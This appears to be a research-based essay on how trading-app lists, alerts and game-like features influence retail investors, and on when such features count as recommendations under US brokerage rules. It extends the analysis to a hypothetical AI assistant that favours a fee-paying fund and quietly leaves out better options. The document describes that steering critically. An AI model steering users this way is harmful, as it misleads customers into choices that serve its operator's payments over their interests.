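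The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of US financial markets, calls trading-app features such as lists and alerts "digital engagement practices". One example is a list of the day's biggest price changes, which shows users a few of the thousands of stocks they could choose from.

### Robinhood's holding counts

The best-known evidence comes from Robinhood, a US broker with a simple phone app and no trading commissions. In 2020, Massachusetts regulators accused it of using game-like features to encourage constant trading. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied what Robinhood's users bought and how those stocks performed afterwards.

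Until August 2020, Robinhood disclosed how many of its users held each stock. The website Robintrack collected these counts about once an hour from May 2018. On the afternoon of 3 August 2020, for example, 645,535 users held Apple. The counts do not show individual trades or amounts, so they do not change when an existing holder buys more shares. They are still a fair guide to buying. In older records from another broker that include both holders and trades, daily changes in the number of holders had an 87% correlation with net purchases.

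Barber and colleagues compared Robinhood's users with US individual investors as a whole. They identified individuals' trades in market records by looking for prices with fractions of a cent, which these orders often receive. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying on Robinhood and 24% among individual investors generally.

This difference alone doesn't show that the app influenced what its users bought. Half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, and earlier research had found that inexperienced investors are more likely to buy stocks that catch their attention. Many also swapped tips on forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets. They might have concentrated their buying in the same ten stocks on any app.

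### How the "Top Movers" list worked

Barber and colleagues studied "Top Movers," one of Robinhood's most prominent lists, to separate the effects of the app from those of its users. The list contained 20 stocks and changed throughout the day. Robinhood ranked stocks by how far their price had moved since the previous day's close, regardless of direction, so a stock that had fallen 12% came above one that had risen 10%. Only companies with a market value above $300 million could appear.

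Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately and give gainers more prominence, while Robinhood mixed them in one list. If that list was directing attention, Robinhood's users should have bought both heavily, while other investors favoured gainers. Barber and colleagues found this pattern. Among the 20 biggest movers, Robinhood's users bought losers at least as eagerly as gainers. Retail investors in general made about 133 fewer net purchases of a loser than of a gainer at the same rank, roughly the effect of dropping ten places in the ranking.

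But perhaps Robinhood just attracted more bargain hunters. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users' Trading Behavior*. They studied the same counts hour by hour and found that the number of holders rose more after extreme falls than after extreme gains, especially right after the price moved. In a 2023 working paper, *Fast and furious*, they put this gap at about 85% of users' average reaction to extreme moves in hourly data, but only 14% in daily data. The gap had almost disappeared after five hours, so a study of whole days would miss most of it.

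A list that treats gainers and losers alike gives users no obvious reason to prefer losers. Many users must already have liked buying falling stocks and could have done so on any app, although the list may have helped them find some. The comparison with other investors is therefore fairly weak evidence about the list's effect.

The $300 million rule provides a better test. Suppose shares in two companies, one worth $305 million and the other $295 million, both move 9% overnight. Only the larger company can appear on the list, and investors have little other reason to treat the two differently. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the cutoff whose shares had moved by similar amounts.

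Buying jumped at the cutoff. In the simplest version of the test, an eligible stock gained about 96 more holders during the day than an ineligible one. Other versions, which used wider ranges of company size or different curves to adjust for it, gave estimates from 49 to 247. Nine of the twelve estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. For comparison, the median stock in the data had 160 holders. Barber and colleagues also tested a false cutoff of $250 million, where the list should have made no difference, and found no jump.

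This is good evidence that the list changed what people bought, because the same inexperienced users were choosing among stocks on both sides of the $300 million cutoff. It applies most directly to companies worth around that amount, and it can't show whether experienced investors would have responded as strongly. Barber and colleagues also had no record of the list, so they had to estimate which stocks were on it from overnight price changes. The 2021 draft states that the app "can" partly drive attention-led trading, but the version published in the Journal of Finance (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) omits the word "can".

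### When the app went down

Robinhood's app failed three times during the study, once for the whole of 2 March 2020. Users of other brokers could trade as usual, so any sudden fall in retail trading during the outages was probably due to Robinhood users being unable to trade.

Barber and colleagues predicted which stocks were likely to attract a rush of Robinhood users, using data such as recent price jumps, trading volume, news coverage and Google searches. On 2 March, retail investors' share of all trades fell by 0.7 percentage points for the average stock, or about 6% of its usual level. For the 50 stocks with the highest predicted attention, it fell by 4.9 points, or 28%.

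A shorter outage the next morning produced similar results. In the June outage, however, the fall was nearly the same for high-attention stocks (0.75 points) as for all stocks (0.68 points).

The outages show that Robinhood's users made up an unusually large share of trading in attention-grabbing stocks, but they can't show why, because an outage removes the users along with the lists. Outages at a broker with equally inexperienced customers and a plain app might have produced the same falls in trading.

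### What heavy buying cost

Barber and colleagues then looked at what happened after Robinhood's users rushed into a stock. Each day, they took the stocks that already had at least 100 holders and were gaining more, and selected the 0.5% with the largest percentage increase in holders. This produced 4,884 events, about nine a day. On average, the number of holders roughly doubled and the price rose 14% that day.

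Over the next 20 trading days, the average abnormal return, which is a stock's return minus the market's over the same period, was −4.7%. For example, if the market rose 1% and the stock fell 3.7%, $1,000 invested in the stock would be worth $963, compared with $1,010 if invested in the market.

Returns were worse after larger jumps in the number of people holding a stock. Barber and colleagues found more than 20,000 events in which a stock's number of holders rose by at least 10% in a day, with an average abnormal return of −1.8%. For the 45 events in which the number rose by at least 750%, the average was −19.6%.

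The losses probably occur because many people buying the same stock at once push its price above what it is worth, and the price then falls back. Barber and colleagues found large losses on the stocks of companies worth less than $1 billion and no clear pattern for larger companies, whose stock prices are harder for small investors to move. The losses remained after the researchers accounted for the fact that prices often fall back after a sharp rise, whoever is buying. Losses also followed rushes into stocks whose price had dropped overnight.

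Some users bought early enough to profit, so the average user's return could have been better than −4.7%. To check, Barber and colleagues compared users' average buying and selling prices from 10 trading days before each rush to 20 days after it. As a group, Robinhood users still lost about 4.3%, or 5.5% relative to the market.

The cutoff test shows that "Top Movers" brought in buyers, and the returns show that losses followed extreme buying, but nobody measured how much of the extreme buying the list caused. When Barber and colleagues used general market records to find the same number of retail buying rushes, 73% matched the ones on Robinhood. Some overlap was inevitable because those records include Robinhood trades, but news and online forums were probably also sending people on several apps to the same stocks. This suggests that the list added to rushes that often had other causes.

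### Experiments with lists and rewards

Randomised experiments can isolate a single feature, but the trading is less realistic. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports an experiment in which 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money to invest in six fictional stocks over seven simulated weeks. The stock prices followed those of real, volatile technology companies. Participants earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on how their portfolio performed.

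A third of the participants used a plain app. Another third earned 100 points for each purchase or sale. Because 1,200 points were worth one cent, trading every stock every week would have earned about eight cents. The rest saw a list of the three most actively traded stocks each week.

Points increased the number of trades by 39%. The list changed what people traded without making them trade more. Listed stocks made up 50% of the value of trades by people shown the list, compared with 44% in the control group. "Top Movers" may have similarly redirected purchases that people were already inclined to make.

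The Commission's *Gamification Revisited* (2024) tested four more features on 3,509 people in a similar simulation. One group saw a feed of posts from invented traders, another could copy a "high performing" trader, and a third saw a table of how many people had bought and sold each stock. All three features promoted the same stocks. The fourth group saw a leaderboard that ranked their weekly returns against other people's.

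The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran a larger experiment with 9,140 people, described in *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024). Participants invested the equivalent of 50p in six companies and three funds, then had five minutes to trade or earn money by copying short codes. Every trade after the first allocation cost 2% of its value, and prices moved unpredictably around the same growth rate, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and not trade again. People in the control group still made 13.6 trades on average.

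The table compares each feature with its own control group.

| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | What people traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points worth almost nothing | Ontario, 2022 | 39% more | No clear change |
| List of most traded stocks | Ontario, 2022 | No clear change | 14% more in listed stocks |
| Feed of other traders' posts | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | 12% more in promoted stocks |
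| Copying a successful trader | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | 18% more in promoted stocks |
| Table of buyers and sellers | Ontario, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaderboard | Ontario, 2024 | 14% fewer | Not a main outcome |
| Push notifications | UK, 2024 | 11% more | High-risk share of trades up 3.5 points |
| Points towards a £10 prize draw | UK, 2024 | 12% more | High-risk share of trades up 2 points |
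| Leaderboard | UK, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Flashing prices | UK, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |

Points may have had a smaller effect in the UK because trades carried a fee there, while trading was free in Ontario. Even so, people in the UK paid real fees to improve their chances in the prize draw, though a chance was worth only 0.1p on average.

The two Ontario displays both showed which stocks other people were trading, but they gave different results. The list that worked named three of the six stocks, while the table that didn't work included all six and left people to compare the numbers. Narrowing the options may therefore matter more than reporting their popularity. This is a guess from two separate experiments, and the displays differed in other ways too.

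The leaderboard results suggest that not every game-like feature increases trading. Such features can also help users. In a newer Ontario experiment, more than 4,000 people built a hypothetical portfolio from eight stocks, and game-like features modestly improved how well they diversified, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*.

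### Messages that interrupt

People see a list only when they open the app, but a push message can reach them while they are doing something else. In the UK experiment, a new message appeared every 15 seconds and stayed on screen for ten, even while people were copying out codes. A typical message read, "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!"

Past gains did not predict future ones in this experiment, so the messages contained no information that could improve anyone's trading. They also covered only the six companies, never the three low-risk funds, which helps explain why a larger share of people's trades went into the riskiest stocks. An assistant that regularly mentioned account C but never account A would be selective in the same way.

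Field studies have found that alerts affect how real investors trade. Moss (2022), cited by Gathergood and colleagues, found that messages about price moves of 5% or more raised trading by Robinhood users by 25% immediately afterwards. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) analysed the records of a large broker that sent customers messages about big price changes and company earnings. The trades these messages prompted had leverage 19 percentage points higher on average than other trades, as the Ontario Securities Commission reported in 2022. Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, magnifies both gains and losses. The effect was stronger among men, younger people and less experienced investors.

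Many investors set their own price alerts so that they don't have to watch prices all day. But an alert about a sudden price change arrives when people are least sure what the change means. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican studied such alerts in an online experiment that Gathergood and colleagues also describe. Participants received an accurate message whenever a price had moved in the same direction three times in a row, although past moves didn't predict the next one. Some people rightly ignored the messages. Others took them as a sign that the price was due to turn, and sold after rises or bought after falls.

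### Whether users end up poorer

The evidence that lists and alerts change what people trade is clearer than the evidence that they cost people money. The economist Ivo Welch used the same Robintrack data and concluded that Robinhood's users mostly held stocks with consistently high trading volumes and did not underperform standard benchmarks. In their own check, Barber and colleagues also found that the overall performance of users' holdings was not reliably different from zero after standard risk adjustments.

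Both findings can be true, because the rushes involved about nine stocks a day out of more than 7,000. If someone put 5% of a portfolio into one of those stocks and it trailed the market by 4.7%, the whole portfolio would trail by only about 0.24%. Someone who chased a new stock every week would do much worse, but that loss might not show in the total if other users did well. Welch's finding is strong evidence against the claim that Robinhood's users generally picked bad stocks, but much weaker evidence about the people who followed every rush.

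Chasing big movers may not hurt every investor. The Ontario Securities Commission's 2022 report cites a study of customers at two German banks in which prominent lists of top movers did not seem to affect returns. These customers were 45 on average and had nine years' experience, so the Commission suggests that such lists may affect younger, newer investors more.

In the UK experiment, none of the features measurably reduced people's returns, but the experiment was far too small to detect the expected loss. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades that notifications caused would lower returns by about 0.15 points. Individual returns varied so much, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points, that comparing groups of about 1,800 people could reliably detect only differences of around two points or more. Five minutes of trading is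 also too short to show the effect of extra fees over several years.

The FCA later examined real accounts in *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), which analysed seven months of records from 176,159 investors between November 2021 and November 2022. The median user of a trading app with five or more engagement features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with one or none. Users of the feature-heavy apps also had worse returns, and the share who lost more than 2% of their income over the period was 4.8 percentage points higher after allowing for differences such as age and sex.

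Almost all of the gap in returns came from cryptoassets and contracts for difference (bets on price movements), which only the feature-heavy apps in this sample sold. These apps may also have attracted people who wanted to gamble, so the comparison can't show that lists and alerts caused the losses. Gathergood and colleagues do not rule out that the features encouraged people to buy risky products. Even if the features did not, the result suggests that which products an app offers can matter more than how it arranges them.

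The companies could have helped settle the question, since an app can easily show a feature to half its users and compare the results. The FCA asked them for any tests of how these features affected customers' trading and returns, but none had run any by the end of 2022.

### From a trading app to an assistant

The finding that short lists direct attention is the one that applies best to assistants. The cutoff test compared stocks that could appear on a list with similar stocks that could not, so it is closer to leaving account A out of an answer than to moving it from first place to third. An assistant's answer may have even more influence, because it usually names fewer than 20 options.

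Prompts at moments of uncertainty probably influence users of AI assistants too. An assistant that could start conversations might write, "Interest rates changed today. Should we look at moving your savings?" Like the alerts in the UK experiment, this message raises a decision the user had not planned to make and gives no reason to make it now. But the user can reply to an assistant. An honest one could then explain that the change was too small to matter, while one that earned $50 for each new account could use the reply to promote C. The trading studies used fixed messages, so they don't show how much a conversation would add to a prompt's effect.

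The size of these losses does not carry over to AI assistants. Robinhood's users lost money partly because so many of them bought the same small stocks on the same day and pushed up the price. Account C pays 3.6% however many people open it, so its customers don't harm each other by choosing the same account. Even for stocks, an assistant that tailored its answers to each user could spread purchases across many companies. Herding could still occur if a popular assistant suggested the same small company to thousands of people on the same morning.

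Varied answers would also be harder to study. Everyone on Robinhood could see the same list, its cutoff was public, and for two years anyone could count how many people held each stock. An assistant's answers are private and may change with a user's history or wording. Researchers could use test accounts to find some of this variation, but they would need records that only the operator and the banks or brokers hold to learn what real users did next and what it cost them.

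## When a list or alert counts as a recommendation under brokerage rules

US brokers have much greater legal duties to a customer when they recommend an investment than when they only supply information about it. The trading-app studies show that lists and alerts change what people buy, but this doesn't establish that they are recommendations, since a list can redirect a lot of money without recommending anything and a recommendation still counts as one even if everyone ignores it.

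### What the label triggers

The main rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), which applies when brokers recommend securities, or strategies for investing in them, to ordinary customers. It requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and not to put its own interests first.

A broker has four duties under this standard. It must disclose the important facts about its service and its conflicts of interest, though disclosure alone doesn't meet the standard. It must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, so that it has a reasonable basis for thinking the recommendation is in this customer's best interest. It must have policies for handling conflicts, and in some cases must reduce or remove them. It must also have policies for complying with the rule as a whole.

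Savings accounts are not securities, so brokerage rules don't cover the $10,000 example. Suppose instead that A, B and C are money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many brokers offer for spare cash. As before, they yield 4.2%, 4.0% and 3.6%, and B gives easier access. C pays the broker $50 for each new investor.

If the broker recommends C, it needs a good reason why C suits this customer despite yielding $60 a year less than A. Such a reason would be enough, because the rule doesn't always require the cheapest product or the one that pays the broker least. The broker can't satisfy the rule just by telling the customer about the $50.

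If the customer finds C in the app and buys it without a recommendation, none of the four duties applies, because the rule excludes trades that customers direct themselves. The broker earns $50 either way, so it has an incentive to get customers to choose C without recommending it. It therefore matters exactly what counts as a recommendation.

### Notice 01-23

The SEC took its idea of a recommendation from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007. By 2001, NASD rules required a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe that any security it recommended was suitable for the customer. People in the industry disagreed about whether and how this requirement applied online.

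NASD Regulation said in *Suitability Rule And Online Communications* (2001) that the suitability rule applied to electronic recommendations just as it did to others. This policy statement, better known as Notice 01-23, doesn't precisely define "recommendation". An important question is whether the customer would reasonably view a message as a "call to action", or a suggestion to make a trade, given its content, context and presentation. The test is objective, so a broker can't escape it by saying that it meant only to inform. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

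Most of the guidance is in the examples. The table pairs those that deal with similar tools.

| Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| A library of research reports that customers can browse, even if some reports rate stocks as a "buy" | An email that urges customers to buy one or more stocks from a "buy" list |
| A search tool that covers a wide range of securities and ranks them by criteria the customer selects | A tool that asks for a customer's goal, age, finances and attitude to risk, then lists specific securities to buy or sell |
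| Email alerts about price changes or news, if the customer signed up for them | A suggestion to buy a specific security, sent because software had analysed the customer's finances or online activity |

Small changes can turn information into a recommendation. A broker that sends a research report at a customer's request may not have recommended anything, but adding a note that the customer should act on the report could make it a recommendation. A tool that suggests a mix of 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash provides only information. If it then lists securities the customer could buy to reach that mix, the two steps together could be a recommendation, even if neither would be one alone.

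NASD Regulation also said that a disclaimer doesn't remove the duty if the message would otherwise reasonably look like a recommendation. It advised brokers to check the circumstances carefully when they send a particular customer unrequested information about a security, whether an employee or a computer program initiated the message. Sending the same message to everyone is not a complete defence, because a broker can take on duties by urging a large group to invest in a security.

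The search tool example has conditions that a customer can't check from the screen. The tool must not favour securities that the broker has rated a "buy" or in which the broker makes a market, meaning that it stands ready to trade them itself. A fund table sorted by yield at the customer's request would fit the example, but one sorted by a score that includes the broker's $50 fee would not, even if the two tables looked much the same.

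The second table doesn't fit a safe example, but that alone doesn't make it a recommendation. Someone would still have to show that it reasonably looked like a suggestion to buy C, and a customer who doesn't know about the fee sees only an ordinary list. The test depends largely on how a message appears, so it is weak at identifying a hidden preference for C, which makes the table misleading without making it look any more like advice.

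### The test in Regulation Best Interest

The SEC kept this approach in its 2019 release. It considers whether a communication "reasonably could be viewed as a 'call to action'" and whether it reasonably would influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. A communication is more likely to count as a recommendation if it is individually tailored, but the determination depends on the facts and circumstances.

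Some firms had asked for a formal definition of "recommendation", but the SEC declined because a fixed definition might cover too much, too little or both. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and other securities firms, supported relying on FINRA's existing concept, and the brokerage Cambridge wrote that the industry fully understood it. Cambridge's claim was reasonable for brokers' phone calls and emails, which had produced years of cases and guidance, but less obviously true for app features that no case had yet tested.

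The SEC listed some kinds of education that generally fall outside the rule. A broker can explain diversification, compare the past returns of shares and bonds, estimate how much someone will need in retirement, or describe the options in an employer's retirement plan. It can also publish a brochure on the risks and benefits of margin, which is borrowing from the broker to invest, but suggesting that a customer buy on margin would be a recommendation.

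The exclusion does not cover educational material that recommends a particular security or strategy, alone or together with other messages. An assistant could therefore explain that people who may need their money soon often value easy access. But if it then showed fund B with a "buy" button, the explanation would be part of a recommendation.

### Fleming's argument about nudges

In January 2021, small investors rushed to buy GameStop and several other stocks, many through trading apps, and Congress held hearings on how the apps had influenced them. That August, the SEC asked the public about digital engagement practices in its *Request for Information and Comments on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Digital Engagement Practices* (2021). Its examples of these practices included curated lists, leaderboards, digital confetti, chatbots and reminders of how many days had passed since a customer's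 last trade. Some apps turned notifications on by default and gave customers no way to turn them off.

The SEC noted that an engagement practice could be a recommendation, depending on the facts, but took no position on whether any of these features broke the law. It also asked whether brokers considered a feature's measured effects when deciding if they had made a recommendation.

Rick Fleming, then the SEC's Investor Advocate, went further in an October 2021 speech, *Investor Protection in the Age of Gamification*. Giving his own views, he argued that Regulation Best Interest might have a serious flaw because its protections depend on whether the broker solicits a trade or the customer chooses it independently. An app can blur this distinction by prompting people to trade more often, or to take more risk, without ever naming a stock. The customer places the order, so the trade looks self-directed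 and the broker owes none of the regulation's four duties.

Fleming wanted the SEC to declare that a broker makes a recommendation when it uses these features to nudge investors in a way that could reasonably be viewed as encouraging trading. If that proved inadequate, Fleming wanted the SEC to rewrite the rule so that its protections no longer depended on a specific recommendation. Fleming also acknowledged that the features had helped new investors enter the market, that judging them one by one would take a lot of the SEC's resources, and that lawsuits were risky where the law was so unclear.

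The gap exists, but it is a little narrower than the speech suggests. Regulation Best Interest also covers investment strategies, which the SEC interprets to include day trading and buying on margin, even if the broker mentions no particular security. A message telling customers to trade every day could therefore already be a recommendation.

Fleming's point is stronger for features that contain no advice. Confetti appears after the customer has placed a trade, and the points in the Ontario experiment increased trading without suggesting any stock or strategy. A regulator would have to stretch the word "recommendation" well beyond its ordinary meaning to cover these features. A broker would also struggle to comply, because it can't easily assess whether more trading is in the best interest of each person who sees the confetti. It would probably have to remove the feature, and a regulator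 that wants this result could ban the feature directly.

### What the advisory committee recommended

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts and investor representatives, wrote in a November 2023 draft that features such as alerts and top investment lists "should be deemed to be making recommendations", especially when combined with frequent push notifications. The final text (SEC Investor Advisory Committee, 2024) is more cautious, stating that such features "may also be deemed" communications that could reasonably be viewed as a call to action.

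The committee approved this version on 7 March 2024 by 17 votes to four, with one abstention (SEC Investor Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on March 7, 2024* (2024)). SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, a frequent critic of new regulation, asked why the committee had toned down its draft so much and put less emphasis on disclosure as a remedy (Peirce's *Change* (2024)). She was mainly concerned with the committee's comments on a separate SEC proposal, but the same revision also softened the wording on lists.

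The committee was firmer on other features. It wanted the SEC to treat a suggestion to copy a particular trader as a recommendation, and to do the same for opening a margin account by default, because the choice of account can itself be an investment strategy. This is the clearest case in the debate of a default counting as advice. The broker has chosen an account type for a new customer who leaves the setting alone, even if that customer never reads anything in favour of margin.

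The committee also proposed a test based on effects, under which a feature would be a recommendation if it encouraged "a statistically significant number of investors to trade". This would solve the problem of hidden steering, because a biased table that sent customers to C would be detectable from sales data even if it looked neutral.

But statistical significance is a poor measure of influence. Suppose a broker shows a list to a million customers and withholds it from another million, of whom 5% trade that day. If 5.07% of the first group trade, the difference is statistically significant, although the list has affected only about 700 people in a million. A broker with 2,000 customers could have a much stronger effect and fail to detect it. The test would also cover an accurate warning that led people to sell a risky fund. Requiring a minimum effect size would help with the first problem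 but not the second, because good information changes behaviour too.

The committee tried to avoid this by excluding educational features not designed to prompt trading. That makes the broker's purpose relevant again, although the objective test of 2001 had left it out.

### The predictive-analytics proposal

In July 2023, the SEC tried to avoid the question of what counts as a recommendation by proposing rules that would apply whether or not a firm had made one. The rules covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investors' behaviour. A firm that used such technology with investors would have to look for conflicts of interest, decide whether any of them put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and eliminate or neutralise those that did.

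In the fund example, the broker's ranking software would have been covered as soon as it guided a customer's choice, whether or not the table was a call to action. If the software ranked C above A because of the $50 fee, the broker would have had to remove the fee from the formula or otherwise cancel its effect.

Powell (2024), in *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC’s predictive analytics proposal*, reports that the advocacy group Better Markets called the proposed rules essential and that the association of state securities regulators supported them with some changes. But SIFMA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade groups for investment funds and advisers strongly criticised them.

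The main objection to the proposal was that it was too broad, and the committee's majority largely agreed. The SEC acknowledged that the definition of covered technology could include analysis in a spreadsheet. The definition of a conflict covered any use of technology that took the firm's interests into account, even if doing so did not harm the customer. Firms rarely buy software that doesn't benefit them, so they might have had to examine almost all of their software. The committee feared that firms would pass the cost on to investors or give up useful tools.

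The majority wanted narrower rules, aimed at AI and predictive analytics that interact directly with investors. It accepted that disclosure can't work for some complex and opaque AI systems, and that firms should have to eliminate or reduce those systems' conflicts. For simpler technology, it wanted to keep disclosure as an option. Two members spoke against the recommendation. One of them, Cristina Martin Firvida, who had by then become the SEC's Investor Advocate, argued that firms should have to eliminate conflicts that result from covered technology, or the effects of those conflicts.

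The criticism of the definitions was fair, but it didn't apply to the proposal's central idea. The SEC could have limited the rules to software that ranks or promotes investments for customers and still required brokers to keep their own fees out of the ranking, but it never tested that version. In June 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew the proposal along with other unfinished rules.

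### Where the regulators stand in 2026

The withdrawal left the recommendation test as the main dividing line. The test still matters in enforcement, since SEC examiners plan new reviews of how brokers comply with Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

In a December 2026 oversight report, FINRA said a quarter of its member firms had told it they used generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's concern that AI agents may go beyond their intended tasks, compound their own errors and leave records that are hard to audit. FINRA suggested that firms limit agents' access to their systems, keep agents away from trading and payments, log agents' actions in detail, and make clear who can shut them down.

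These safeguards mostly concern what an agent can do, but an assistant that can't place a trade can still recommend one. The detailed logs may be the most useful safeguard here, because an examiner would need the actual conversations to judge their content, context and presentation.

Neither regulator appears to have set a separate test for when a chatbot's reply is a recommendation, so brokers with their own assistants have to work from the 2001 and 2019 texts. Under those texts, software can clearly make recommendations, but it is unclear which replies count.

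### Massachusetts against Robinhood

A Massachusetts case against Robinhood came closest to testing app features. State regulators filed a complaint in December 2020 and amended it in October 2021. They accused the company of using lists, prompts and game-like features to push inexperienced customers towards frequent trading, and of failing to keep its platform running when demand was high.

The complaint relied partly on a 2020 Massachusetts rule that makes brokers fiduciaries when they give investment advice or recommendations to ordinary customers. Fiduciaries must put the customer's interests before their own, and the rule is stricter than Regulation Best Interest. Robinhood replied that it was a self-directed broker that made no recommendations, and sued to have the rule struck down.

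A lower court agreed with Robinhood in 2022 that the state's securities regulator had exceeded his authority. In August 2023, the Supreme Judicial Court, the highest court in Massachusetts, reversed that decision. It held that the regulator had the power to make the rule and that federal law did not override it. The state could then proceed with its fiduciary claim, but the court didn't decide whether Robinhood's lists and alerts amounted to advice.

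The Massachusetts Securities Division and Robinhood settled in January 2024, before anyone had decided whether Robinhood's lists and alerts counted as recommendations. The consent order, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* (2024), describes customers with a median age of about 31 and a median account of about $240. More than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and 25 of them made a total of 125,790 trades.

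The order covers several lists. New customers might see a "First List" on the home screen, made up of stocks Robinhood had chosen for their popularity on its platform. Customers could also browse a "100 Most Popular" list. Robinhood sent some customers a one-time alert after they had put money into their accounts. It began, "Choosing stocks is hard," and invited them to get started by checking which prices were changing the most. Tapping the alert opened the "Top Movers" list. A similar alert invited customers to look at the most popular stocks if they couldn't decide what to buy.

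Under the 2001 notice, the lists alone would be hard to classify as recommendations because they were the same for everyone, named many stocks and gave no reason to buy any of them. But Robinhood picked the criterion and put one of the lists on the home screen, whereas customers directed the searches in the safe examples.

The alerts came closer to being recommendations. Nobody had asked for them, and they went to people who had money ready to invest and might not know what to do with it. "Get started" is a call to act, and the link led to a limited group of stocks. In Robinhood's favour, the first alert was only a prompt to check some prices, and "Top Movers" included falling stocks as well as rising ones. The argument that it was a recommendation depends on reading the alert and the list together, as the notice allows. A new investor might well have taken them to mean "choose one of these",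 but a tribunal could reasonably have decided either way.

The order does not answer this question. It finds two violations of state law, unethical conduct and failure to supervise, and faults Robinhood for lacking reasonable procedures to supervise its engagement features. It does not find that Robinhood broke the fiduciary rule or recommended a stock. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the allegations about its app.

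Robinhood paid $7.5 million under an order that covered the lists and alerts and also settled a separate investigation into a 2021 data breach. The breach exposed the names, email addresses or phone numbers of about 117,000 people in Massachusetts, and Robinhood did admit the facts of it. The order doesn't divide the fine between the two matters.

For customers in Massachusetts, the order also required several changes:

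- Robinhood had to label lists built from its own data, so that customers would not mistake them for data on the whole market.
- It could no longer send general alerts that promoted specific lists.
- It had to give up confetti and other celebrations tied to how often people traded, along with features that imitated games of chance.
- It had to remove emojis from the steps of a transaction.
- It had to hire an independent consultant to check the changes and review how it used lists with inexperienced customers.

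Robinhood had stopped using the confetti in March 2021 and the two alerts by January 2022, so part of the order made earlier changes permanent. Robinhood could keep the lists themselves, which fits the distinction between a list that customers can look up and a message that sends them to it, although the order doesn't present this as a rule.

Robinhood reads the case as concerning past practices and supervision, and as leaving intact its position that it is a self-directed broker that does not recommend investments. The order gives this reading some support, because Robinhood settled without admitting the allegations and so did not concede that its lists were advice. But the order does not endorse Robinhood's position. It also shows that a state can act against engagement features under its ethics and supervision rules without first proving that the features were recommendations.

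### Three replies from an assistant

Suppose the broker that offers funds A, B and C adds an AI assistant to its app. The test would apply to the assistant's replies. The rule would not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose operator isn't a broker, though other laws might.

A customer asks for all the broker's money market funds in order of yield, and the assistant returns a complete table with the highest-yielding fund at the top. This is probably not a recommendation, because the customer chose the criterion and the assistant applied it without favouring any fund. The search tool in the 2001 notice worked in much the same way.

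The answer is less certain if the customer asks, "Where should I put $10,000?" and gets the same table, because the assistant has then chosen yield as the criterion in reply to a request for advice. If it also marks the first row "top choice" or adds a button to buy only that fund, the table starts to look like a suggestion. A table that leaves out A no longer fits the safe example, but a customer who can't see the omission has no more reason to view the table as a call to action.

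If the assistant asks about the customer's age, savings and plans, then replies, "C is the best fund for you," that is almost certainly a recommendation. The reply names one security and uses the customer's personal details to tell them it suits them, like the portfolio tool in the notice. Adding "this is not financial advice" would not change that.

The broker would then need a reasonable basis for believing that C was in this customer's best interest even though A yields $60 a year more, and the $50 that C pays the broker is not such a basis. "A is the best fund for you" would also be a recommendation, but one that is much easier to defend, so calling a message a recommendation doesn't imply that the broker did anything wrong. The rule doesn't require a broker to refuse an order that goes against its advice, so a customer who hears the case for A can still buy C.

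**An unprompted suggestion.** The assistant detects idle cash in the account and writes, "You have $10,000 earning nothing. Shall I move it into C?" This is also very likely a recommendation, because it closely matches the notice's example of software that analyzes a customer's activity and sends a specific suggestion. C would earn the customer $360 a year more than idle cash, but to meet its duty the broker would also have to consider reasonable alternatives such as A.

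A vaguer message, such as "Interest rates changed today. Would you like to see some funds?", would be harder to classify. It names no security and resembles Robinhood's alert about choosing stocks. But if the customer says yes and the assistant shows C first with an order already filled in, a regulator could treat the whole sequence as one recommendation. This matters more for an assistant than for an app with fixed screens because a conversation can lead to a purchase through many small steps that each look like information or a question.

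An assistant can make a recommendation by staying silent. When a broker agrees to monitor a customer's account, the SEC considers each review that leads to no suggested change an implicit recommendation to hold. Suppose a customer who owns C asks the assistant to check every month whether to keep it, and the broker has agreed to provide that service. A month without a message then counts as advice to keep C.

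## When interface design breaks dark-pattern law

A fund table secretly sorted by fees may fall outside the brokerage rules because it looks no more like advice than an honest table does, but dark-pattern law can still apply. A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make, and it can be illegal even if it recommends nothing. No single statute covers every dark pattern. An assistant that pushes account C might break general consumer law, privacy law, platform law or the EU's AI Act, and a regulator would have to prove different things under each.

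### How well dark patterns work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a representative sample of Americans a plan that supposedly protected them from identity theft. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who chose the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens of information that people could not skip immediately, and a confusing final question.

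| Version | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
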